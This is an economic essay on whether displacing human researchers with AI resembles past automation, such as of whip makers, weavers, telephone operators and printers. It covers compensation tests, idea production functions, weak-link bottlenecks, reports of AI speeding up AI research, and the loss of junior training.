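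### Could a whip maker have said the same?

A whip maker in 1920 could have made several of these arguments. His skill had taken years to learn, he may have enjoyed using it, and the car companies didn't share his trade's values. He could also have warned that the skill would no longer be passed on, as the medallists fear for mathematics and Carol Martin feared for whip making in Westfield. A braider who moved to a fishing-line factory might have felt, like the doctoral student, that this was not the job he had chosen. These losses are real, and they are good reasons to help the people affected or to preserve a craft on a small scale. But they don't give an engineer a reason to prefer a theorem proved by a person, any more than they gave drivers a reason to buy whips.

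The argument about joint products is that other people will be worse off without mathematical understanding, which has been useful in fields far from where it began. A whip maker could hardly have argued this about braiding. Knowing how to braid helped some firms move into fishing line, but few people outside the trade lost anything when the knowledge disappeared. The mathematician's argument becomes weaker if AI can also apply the mathematics by itself, because an engineer might then get everything she needs without anyone understanding the theory.

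Barak says that people need an educated society to control their own future as AI becomes more powerful. Braverman thinks that nobody can govern a world in which machines do most of the thinking if everyone simply accepts what the machines produce. This is probably the clearest difference between mathematicians and whip makers, because drivers never needed whip makers to keep cars under control. But the argument supports teaching mathematics to many people more than it supports paying 8,000 of them to do research, unless teachers need to learn from active researchers.

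A whip maker's customers also decided what a good whip was worth. Mathematicians have had much more freedom because, as Barak points out, universities pay their salaries but largely let other mathematicians judge the work. Braverman's proposal depends on this arrangement. Mathematicians can always decide among themselves which questions are interesting, but they can't make anyone else pay for the answers, and a government that funds mathematics mainly for its uses in engineering may not accept their new definition of good research.

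## Economic arguments for accepting the loss of a craft, and for mourning it

Economists who argue for accepting the end of a craft usually start with its customers. An engineer who needs a theorem, for example, gains when AI can prove it cheaply, whatever mathematicians lose. These economists add, as Albrecht does, that the money she saves can pay for other people's work.

Ricardo set out this reasoning in a chapter he added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, before explaining why he no longer fully believed it. If better machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many, some stocking makers lose their jobs. Their employers still have the money that used to pay them, so they hire people to make something else. Ricardo thought there would always be something else to make, because he agreed with Adam Smith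 that the stomach limits how much food a person wants, but that the desire for clothes, furniture and other comforts has no obvious limit.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy and creative destruction

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's joke about horses referred to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed, so each job a machine takes leaves one fewer for people. People who believe this often want to shorten hours to share out the work. Joshua Freeman's history *Working-Class New York* describes how Harry Van Arsdale, a leader of the city's electricians, campaigned from 1958 for a four-hour day as an answer to automation. In January 1962 his members struck and won a 25-hour week, plus five hours of guaranteed overtime. The agreement created fewer jobs than expected.

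No other union in the city achieved anything similar, yet unemployment there fell from 5.3 per cent in 1963 to 3.1 per cent in 1969. Freeman credits a strong economy and government spending on the Vietnam War. The amount of work was evidently not fixed. But this argument concerns the total number of jobs, and it was little help to the city's elevator operators, whose number fell from over 24,000 in 1950 to 11,000 in 1970.

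The economist Joseph Schumpeter made a broader case for acceptance in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He used the term "creative destruction" for the way new products and methods continually replace old industries with new ones. He argued that this process raised living standards far more than price competition between firms selling the same thing. He pointed out that queens had always had silk stockings, and that capitalism's achievement was to make them cheap enough for factory girls. That would not have happened if every threatened trade had won protection.

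This argument is strong over a century, because almost everyone alive today benefits from the destruction of trades their ancestors may have practised, but it is weaker over one working life. Schumpeter himself saw no point in preserving dying industries indefinitely, but he did see some point in making their decline orderly, since a sudden collapse can harm other businesses.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

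In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge changes that help some people and hurt others. Under their compensation test, a change is efficient if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still gain, even if they never do so. Suppose a machine saves a million buyers $15 each and costs 1,000 craftsmen $10,000 each. The buyers gain $15 million and the craftsmen lose $10 million, so the change passes the test.

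| | Each buyer | Each craftsman | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays compensation | +$15 | −$10,000 | +$5 million |
| Each buyer pays $10 | +$5 | $0 | +$5 million |

The machine passes the test because the people who gain from it could compensate the craftsman and still be better off, even if they don't compensate him. He can therefore accept that the machine is efficient and still object that it has ruined him. Kaldor thought that whether to pay compensation was a political question, which economists had no special authority to answer.

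The test also counts every dollar equally. If losing a dollar hurts a craftsman more than one and a half times as much as gaining one helps a buyer, the first row does more harm than good. That seems likely, since $15 buys lunch and a loss of $10,000 can mean losing a home. Compensating the craftsmen solves this problem, but if getting each dollar to them costs more than 50 cents, the $5 million surplus disappears.

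Hicks later argued that if a society keeps accepting efficient changes, nearly everyone will probably end up better off. A craftsman who loses $10,000 once would need to gain $15 from each of 667 other changes to make up for it. He might do so over a long life in a fast-growing economy, but a craftsman of sixty probably won't.

### What Ricardo's example shows

Ricardo came to think he had overlooked a way machinery could hurt workers as a class. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000: £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 pays wages. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000 a year, which leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine.

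| | Before | While they build the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist ends the middle year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After he spends his usual £2,000 profit, only £5,500 is left for wages, so at the same wage he can employ 58 per cent fewer people. His income hasn't changed, so he has no reason to mind that the country produces half as much.

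The example shows that a machine can benefit its owner and still reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo concluded that workers' fear of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error". He didn't claim that machines usually have this effect, because his example assumed a sudden invention paid for with money meant for wages, whereas real inventions spread gradually and are mostly paid for from new savings. He also expected cheaper goods to help capitalists save more and eventually hire as many people as before. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and support no jobs at home.

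Ricardo's example works only under special assumptions, and *Ricardo on Machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2016) finds two sets of them. In one, the machine makes a good that isn't needed for producing everything else. The example also requires total output to fall, which did not happen in cotton.

Ricardo's shorter example about horses is closer to most automation. A farmer who employs 100 men discovers that he can harvest more by replacing fifty of them with horses and giving the horses their food. The horse is the machine here, a century before the tractor replaced it. The displaced men find work only if the farmer's extra income pays for it, perhaps in a factory or as servants. Ricardo noted that workers therefore do better when the rich spend their money on servants than on furniture.

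Acemoglu and Johnson stress that employers' demand for labour depends on how much one more worker would add to output, not on average output per worker. Suppose ten people make 100 chairs a week, and with a new machine two people make 200. Average output rises from 10 chairs per worker to 100, but a third worker might add almost nothing. New tasks in the railway age helped to raise wages by making extra workers useful again.

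Ricardo's reason for changing his mind is less certain. MIT Stone Center (2026) attributes the change to his seeing weavers' wages collapse. Acemoglu and Johnson consider this likely, because he had rejected a similar argument from the writer John Barton in 1817 and entered Parliament in 1819, when weavers' protests were at a peak. But they know of no decisive moment, and in his chapter Ricardo argues from invented numbers and doesn't mention hand weavers.

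### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

The best evidence on who bears the loss comes from American telephone exchanges. In 1920, about 2 per cent of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years, AT&T replaced most local operators with dial equipment in exchanges that served over half the country.

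Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used differences in when cities switched to dial telephones. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not until 1939. The main comparison covers 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched before the 1940 census.

To find out what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,500 of them from one census to the next and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. They used family trees from a genealogy website to follow women whose surnames changed when they married. For later generations, they compared young women's employment before and after each city switched. This comparison covers white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, because AT&T hired almost only young white women as operators.

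| Group | Outcome | Change after automation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Existing operators | Still an operator up to ten years later | −8 |
| Existing operators over 25 | Still in any job | −7 |
| Existing operators who still worked | In a lower-paid occupation than before | +10 |
| Later young women | Working as an operator | −0.66 |
| Later young women | In any job | +0.03 |

The change hurt existing operators, especially the older ones. Later cohorts of young women were as likely to have a job as earlier ones. More of them became secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants, which paid less and mostly hired the youngest. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, so Feigenbaum and Gross think that businesses found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

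The estimate for later cohorts of women is less precise than it appears in the table, and its margin of error doesn't quite rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs. The wage data also don't rule out a 10 per cent change in either direction. Local economies adjusted less well during the Depression and in cities that depended on manufacturing.

Telephone operators were easier for the labour market to absorb than most experts would be, because up to 40 per cent of them left each year and many would soon have gone anyway. A radiologist who has trained for thirteen years has more in common with the operators over 25, who had made a career of the job, than with the younger ones.

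### Workers with long service

Losing a long-held job is expensive even when automation isn't the cause. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) uses Pennsylvania tax and employment records from 1974 to 1986 to follow 9,568 people who left their employers after at least six years and 14,028 who stayed. It looks separately at firms whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30 per cent from its peak, to exclude most people who had resigned or done their jobs badly.

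Six years after leaving such a firm, workers earned about $1,500 less per quarter than they otherwise would have, or 25 per cent of their old pay. At that rate, a worker would lose the craftsman's $10,000 in less than two years. Workers' pay had started to fall three years before they left, and it showed little sign of recovering after the third year away. People who left healthier firms made up their losses within three to five years.

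Changing to a different kind of work made the loss of earnings worse. Displaced manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job earned 18 to 20 per cent less than expected, while those who left manufacturing earned 38 per cent less. A displaced translator who moves to another profession may also take a large cut in earnings.

These figures come from a period with a severe recession, but Jacobson and colleagues estimate that the average loss would have been only 30 per cent smaller in a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's. They also left out anyone who earned nothing for a whole calendar year, so they may have missed some of the worst cases. According to *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement*, a few later researchers doubt that job loss itself causes such large and lasting damage. But *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (2020) also found substantial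 losses after the Great Recession of 2007–09. These losses came mainly from lower hourly pay, probably because workers had lost the use of specific skills or a job that suited them well.

### How New York's printers got paid

New York's newspaper printers are a rare example of workers who lost out to automation and received compensation. They set type on Linotypes, machines that cast lines of text in hot metal, and belonged to a powerful union led by Bertram Powers. By the early 1960s, computers could do much of the typesetting. *The Long Goodbye* (Vanity Fair, 2012) describes the 114-day strike of 1962–63 as a battle over technology that helped to close four of the city's newspapers.

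For years the publishers and printers couldn't agree on how to share the savings from automation. The publishers gave the printers a veto over new automation equipment and soon regretted it, according to Time's *Another Blackout in New York*. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the wages it would save. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that the owner got rid of the computer instead. Printers also had the right to reset advertisements and stock tables that outside shops had already set. This useless work protected the printers' income and cost the newspapers $1.2 million a year.

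The veto became less valuable in May 1974, when the Daily News printed two million papers a day during a printers' strike. According to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*, Powers still won lifetime job guarantees at The New York Times, and the agreement of 29 July 1974 let publishers automate typesetting but required them to guarantee the jobs of 1,785 printers, 810 of them at the Times. Union members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*. The Times set its last issue on Linotypes four years later.

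The guarantee probably cost the publishers less than it sounds. Most of the printers who went on strike in 1962 were in their forties, so by 1974 many were within fifteen years of retirement, and the publishers didn't have to replace those who retired. The agreement did nothing for young people who might have become printers. Freeman finds that New York's unions generally protected their members better than they protected blue-collar jobs for later generations. That priority is sensible if later generations can find other work as easily as the young women in Feigenbaum and Gross's study.

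But the printers got this deal because they had spent years making automation difficult, not because they had lost more than other workers. Telephone operators had no comparable power, since company-run unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s. Most freelance translators have no union that could stop a customer from using AI.

### Income, standing and the activity itself

Job guarantees preserved the printers' income, but people who mourn a craft often miss something else, perhaps the respect it brought them or the work itself.

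Richard Wald, who knew the printers at the New York Herald Tribune, told Vanity Fair that "they were the newspaper, in their minds", which explains why a secure wage might not have consoled them. Powers, quoted by Labor Arts, spoke of the union's history of "craft pride and identity". Wald also compared the printers to people making horseshoes in the age of the car, but this is misleading, like the buggy-whip comparison, because readers still wanted newspapers.

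In his lecture *Useful Work versus Useless Toil* (1884), the Victorian designer and socialist William Morris said that work is worth doing if it offers the hope of rest, of a useful product and of pleasure in the work itself. He was happy for machines to do unpleasant jobs, and blamed the pursuit of profit for making so much other work joyless. His own firm sold handmade furnishings that most working people couldn't afford. Somebody has to pay for the extra time if craftsmen are to enjoy using slower methods.

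The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explains in *After Virtue* (1981) why some of what people lose with a craft is hard to replace. He imagines giving a child sweets to play chess, and extra sweets for winning. A child who cares only about the sweets has good reason to cheat. But the child may come to value the analysis, imagination and competition that chess involves, which cheating can't provide. The sweets are an external good, like money or status, which people can get in many other ways. The pleasures of playing well are internal goods, available only through chess or something very similar.

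MacIntyre counts only some skilled work as a practice, including architecture but not bricklaying. By this standard, de Prony's adders had little to lose besides their pay, while mathematicians have a great deal. Morris would probably have objected, since he thought nearly all useful work could be a pleasure. The experience of workers on the Mathematical Tables Project gives his view some support, because they gained confidence and team spirit from very simple arithmetic.

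### What money can repair

A payment can replace lost income if it covers the whole loss and not just the first few months, but it does less to restore workers' standing. A guarantee that workers have negotiated probably hurts their pride less than relief they have to ask for, but it can't make other people need them again.

Money can also buy time for the activity. A mathematician with a pension can go on proving theorems, though perhaps with fewer colleagues. A retired printer could buy a Linotype, but he couldn't recreate a composing room full of printers racing to finish the morning edition. Some of the satisfaction also came from doing work that people depended on, and people seldom depend on a hobby.

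These losses can change the result of the compensation test. Suppose each craftsman in the earlier example loses $10,000 in income but enjoys the work enough that he wouldn't give it up for less than $16,000. Full compensation would then cost $16 million, which is more than the buyers gain, so the machine fails the test. A calculation based only on wages would leave out his enjoyment of the work. But the craftsman's figure is hard to check, and he has a reason to exaggerate it. Some people also dislike their work, so they lose less than their wages.

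### Who has a claim on the public

Lost income gives people the strongest claim. The loss can be large and falls on a few people, while the benefits go to many. People also have to commit to long training before they can know what machines will do, and hardly anyone can insure privately against choosing badly. Older hand weavers had a claim of this kind, as the royal commission's advice to change trades came too late for them.

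This argument supports insurance for everyone who loses a long-held job, not a special fund for people displaced by AI. A machinist whose employer loses business to imports may lose just as much, and needs help just as badly. If the insurance covered half the drop in pay, for example, a worker with the average loss in Pennsylvania would have received about $3,000 a year. The case for help also depends on need, so it is weaker for a highly paid radiologist than for a freelance translator with no savings.

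Braverman is right to treat money and prestige as separate complaints. Losing prestige gives people a much weaker claim than losing money, because nobody has a right to other people's admiration. Governments and employers can still show workers at least some respect by warning them honestly and giving them a say in how the change happens.

It is even harder to justify spending public money on work because people enjoy doing it. Many taxpayers have never had a job they enjoyed, and it would be unfair to make a cleaner pay for a mathematician's enjoyment. The case is better if the work also benefits other people, for example by producing useful understanding or preserving something they want to see. The 2013 grant for the Westfield whip factory is easiest to defend as a benefit to future visitors. It could hardly have compensated the braiders who lost their jobs in the 1920s, since nearly all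 of them must have died long before.

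## Research as a source of growth and of further automation

Research has a stronger case for public funding than whip making because its results can help people who never paid for them, but this wider benefit also makes research more valuable to automate.

Any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up, whereas a piece of cloth wears out and only one person can wear it at a time. Once a chemist has found a better dye, every dye works can use the recipe and other chemists can build on it, although a patent can restrict its use for some years. Economists call such goods non-rival, and Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on them in 1990.

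The gains from research can therefore be much larger than researchers' pay. Suppose that AI makes discoveries that raise output by 1 per cent throughout a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, a gain of $300 billion a year. If a million researchers each lost $100,000 a year as a result, their losses would total $100 billion, and the winners could compensate them in full with a third of the gain. Automating research could pass the compensation test easily, provided that AI finds things people would have missed or found much later.

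Research also produces the machines that displace other workers. Hand weavers kept their trade for decades partly because inventors took so long to make the power loom work well. Unlike the power loom, AI can help design its successor, so replacing researchers with AI could shorten the time everyone else has to adjust.

### The idea production function

Economists often describe discovery with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new discoveries from the research effort and the stock of existing ideas:

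dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it.
- L is research effort, traditionally the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is below 1, they make fewer than that, perhaps because some of them duplicate one another's work.
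- φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries make the next one easier. If it is negative, they make it harder, perhaps because researchers have already found the easy ones.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found strong evidence in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. In their best-known example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

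Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from that work. Dividing both sides of the equation by A then gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth rate = δL / A³

Each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. If research effort grows by 3 per cent a year, ideas grow by only 1 per cent. Countries have long kept ideas growing by sending more people into research, but they can't keep doing so if their populations stop growing.

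### What changes when machines do the research

Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, but a company can add AI researchers as soon as it has the chips to run them. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) calls AI a form of "synthetic labor" that its owners can copy almost instantly.

The more important change is that L now depends on A. Better ideas lead to better chips and programs, which do more research and produce more ideas. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how strongly research effort responds to A. The table uses the same values of λ and φ as before.

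| Increase in research effort when ideas increase by 1% | Growth rate of ideas after their stock has doubled |
|---|---|
| 0% (a fixed number of researchers) | One-eighth of the old rate |
| 2% | Half |
| 3% | The same |
| 4% | Double |

Even with this loop, progress can slow. In the second row, AI improves itself throughout, but the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

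In Jones and Tonetti's model, 1 per cent more ideas makes machines 4.1 per cent more productive if they improve as they have across American business, and 10 per cent if they improve as computers have. Both figures are above the 3 per cent at which growth stays constant, which helps to explain why growth in the model explodes once machines can do everything. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones similarly found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that a few tasks machines couldn't do might be enough to prevent it.

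### Why research might speed up only fivefold

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days. Reading, calculation and coding take 80 of them. The other 20 go on an experiment that can't begin until the rest is finished. If AI does the first part in no time at all, the project still takes 20 days, so it is five times as fast. For an automated share s of the original time, the greatest possible speed-up is:

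1 / (1 − s)

Improving the AI's coding cannot raise this limit, because the coding already takes no time. Automating more of the remaining tasks would raise it sharply, to 20-fold if the automated tasks made up 95 per cent of the original time and to 100-fold if they made up 99 per cent. If AI makes the first 80 days only ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6-fold.

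The fivefold limit applies to a single project. If the 20 days are mostly waiting, a laboratory with enough equipment can run many experiments at once, and its total output may rise more than fivefold. If those days require a researcher's full attention, she can complete only five times as many projects as before.

Even five times the research doesn't mean five times the growth for long. Suppose that ideas had been growing by 1 per cent a year and research effort by 3 per cent, and that AI then multiplies research effort by five once and for all. With φ still at −2, the equation gives these results:

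| Years after the speed-up | Growth rate of ideas | Stock of ideas compared with no speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | × 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.5% | × 1.27 |
| 20 | 1.8% | × 1.41 |
| 50 | 1.2% | × 1.60 |
| Eventually | 1.0% | × 1.71 |

A 71 per cent increase in ideas would still be an enormous gain. But researchers would use up the easier discoveries sooner, and growth would fall back unless AI automated more of their work.

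### Weak links in research and in the economy

Charles Jones calls tasks like the 20-day experiment weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his remark that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not grown by nearly as much.

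How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is below one, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, while output of all the other tasks stays the same. With an elasticity of σ (sigma), total output is multiplied by:

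(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s at 0.8 and σ at 0.5, output rises fivefold, as in the research example. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output only about doubles. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited software at no cost would raise national output by 2 per cent or less at either value of σ.

These calculations probably understate the gains, because they don't count the work that displaced workers could do on the remaining tasks. If AI did all the coding in a laboratory, some of the programmers could help to run experiments. Retraining them might take years, but output would eventually rise further.

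Jones and Tonetti also simulate the whole economy. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises only to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, and incomes become infinite around 2060. Growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak links. Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops being usable at that point and the result should not be read as a forecast.

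The forecasts depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks American industries had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If ChatGPT had reported automation at twice its true rate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

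Some critics think Jones and Tonetti are too cautious. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen much earlier and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. Past automation is a reasonable guide to the next few years, but it can't show whether AI will leave any weak links in research, because no earlier machine could choose a hypothesis.

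### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies are a good place to look for weak links because so much of their research happens on computers. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, complete the tasks researchers give them, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

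| Task | Completed without human help | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46% (October) | 23% (March) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35% (October) | 13% (March) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% (August to mid-October) | |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% (August to mid-October) | |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they have learned not to give agents hopeless tasks, the success rate would rise even if the agents were no better. The figures also cover only delegated work, so they don't mean that AI does 46 per cent of OpenAI's research.

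The gap between 79 and 25 per cent illustrates the bottleneck. Suppose a project is half monitoring and half writing this kind of code, and that each success saves all of a person's time and each failure saves none. People still have to do 48 per cent of the work, so the project goes about 2.1 times as fast. Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 2.7 times, while raising the success rate for code-writing to 79 per cent would raise it to 4.8 times.

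OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It named computing power as another limit. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. The report also described teams that used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Similarly, Andy Jones's colleagues at Anthropic stopped bringing him their questions.

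People may not be the only ones choosing research ideas for long. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment and said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they also credited Codex, OpenAI's agent, with helping produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. One had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

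Between August and October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure at Anthropic how much faster AI itself is improving, which none of the figures above measures. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

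That is some of the best evidence so far that the loop from AI to research and back is working, but it has serious gaps. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential material, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

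OpenAI's models have also been improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the models' error in predicting text from the company's own collection of code. This error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. More computing power or better training data could explain some of the acceleration, so research has not necessarily become seven times faster.

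AI may not speed up chemistry or biology as much as software research. Software researchers can test many of their ideas on a computer within hours, whereas a biologist may have to wait months for mice to age.

### A materials-science study that nobody should rely on

A November 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to provide the missing evidence from another field. It claimed to follow more than 1,000 scientists at a large American company as they began to use AI to design materials. With AI, they supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials. The study also reported that the best scientists gained most and that 82 per cent of the scientists enjoyed their work less.

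In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the findings, and asked for the paper to be removed from public circulation. Toner-Rodgers had left the university by then. The numbers still appear in articles about AI and science, perhaps because they are neat answers to the questions people most want to ask, but they provide no evidence that AI helps research or makes it less enjoyable.

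### Who gets the new tasks?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that new technology automates some tasks but also creates others in which people have an advantage, and that these new tasks bring displaced workers back into employment. Railways created work for signalmen, for example, and computers created work for programmers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks in the United States roughly made up for the work lost to automation in the four decades after the Second World War, but have not kept up since the late 1980s.

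A new task won't necessarily go to a person, because an employer will give it to whoever does it more cheaply. Suppose that AI designs a new kind of machine part, and somebody has to check that each one fits older equipment. A technician who earns $50 an hour can check ten parts an hour, so each check costs $5. If a check by AI costs $8, the technician gets the work. When the cost of an AI check falls to $2, she can keep the work only by accepting $20 an hour.

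In the past, people had plenty of time before that happened. Programming provided work for decades because someone had to invent each machine or program that took over a part of it. AI could shorten this period at both ends, by inventing new tasks faster and by learning to do them sooner. Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine:

| | New tasks each year | Years before machines take over | New tasks that people are doing at any time |
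|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| AI does the research | 50 | 3 | 150 |

In the second row, AI creates five times as many tasks, but people have only half as much new work and have to change jobs every three years instead of once in a career. If training takes four years, most people will never do the new work. If AI can do a new task from the first day, Acemoglu and Restrepo's mechanism brings nobody back into work.

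Jones and Tonetti's model treats most inventions as new ways to do old tasks, so it doesn't rely on new tasks to provide work for people whose jobs are automated. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This approach leaves out some real changes, such as the arrival of computer repair, but it is a useful reminder that an invention doesn't always create a new job.

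Even without being better at the work, people could still have an advantage in particular kinds of jobs, where customers want a person, as they do in sport, or where the law requires one. Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument is therefore good reason to expect new jobs while AI is still poor at some tasks, but it doesn't guarantee them once AI both invents and performs the new tasks.

### When only the result matters

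Much applied research, which sets out to solve a practical problem, is like weaving in that the customer wants the product. A patient with cancer doesn't care whether a person or a machine found the drug, and a researcher's pleasure in finding it is no reason for anyone to wait. The case for automating research is stronger than it was for cloth, because a discovery can help every patient with the disease, and those who die before it arrives can't be compensated.

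Even so, AI won't necessarily deliver drugs as quickly as it finds them. Suppose it takes four years to find a promising compound and eight to test it on people. If AI finds the compound in a day, the process takes about eight years instead of twelve, which is only 1.5 times as fast. AI could help more by choosing better compounds. If one in five passed its trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs.

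The people who run those trials may be in more demand than ever, at least until AI can predict results well enough to replace some of the trials. The chemists who used to look for compounds are more like the hand weavers. They may need help with lost income, but it would be wrong to slow the search to save their jobs.

The customers for curiosity-driven research, done with no particular use in mind, are harder to identify. They are often mainly other researchers, who want the understanding that comes with a discovery as well as the result. Patients aren't waiting for a theorem about prime numbers, for example, so letting people take their time over it seems to do little harm.

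Research done out of curiosity may turn out to be useful only later, as number theory did for encryption, and a theorem that arrives thirty years late can delay everything that depends on it. Curiosity-driven and practical research also overlap. A biologist who studies how a bacterium defends itself because she finds it interesting may end up with a tool for treating disease.

People and machines can both work on the same question. A mathematician who spends a year on a problem doesn't stop engineers from using the AI's answer in the meantime. Her work may compete with the AI for money, but a mathematician costs little compared with a laboratory or a data centre. A government could therefore let AI do as much applied research as possible and still pay some people to follow their curiosity, without making any patient wait longer for a drug.

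## Training successors and checking the machines' work

Society may also need human researchers to judge what AI produces. Drivers could tell whether a car worked without asking a buggy-whip maker, but people outside a field usually can't tell whether its proofs or experiments are sound. If the researchers who can tell retire without successors, nobody may notice when AI gets something wrong.

### What juniors learn from routine work

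Doctoral students in mathematical subjects spend years working through technical arguments. According to *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, an article by machine-learning theorists, students learn this way to tell when an approach is promising and which questions are worth asking. AI can now do much of this work for them. It helped the theorists write a 50-page paper in three weeks instead of several months. They estimated that about a quarter of the AI's proofs were wrong, but they could find and fix the mistakes because they had learned to write proofs without AI.

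Juniors used to become experts while doing routine work that their employers needed anyway. Suppose a junior earns $60,000 a year and spends three years doing routine work worth $50,000 a year. Training her costs her employer $30,000 in total. If AI can do the same work for $5,000 a year, her work is worth only $5,000 a year, and the cost of training her rises to $165,000.

Suppose she brings in $40,000 a year more than her pay once she is trained. The employer used to recover the cost in nine months, but now needs just over four years, and she may leave before then. Each employer therefore has a reason to let somebody else do the training. Autor and Thompson's junior engineers are in this position because AI can do their basic programming.

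Universities train researchers without expecting a profit from them, so they may keep training them for longer than companies do. But their students can still use AI to skip the hard work. Baker quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who says that graduate students need "time and space to struggle" and that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation".

### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

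*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could affect. The table shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, set at 100 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
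| Two most exposed groups | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

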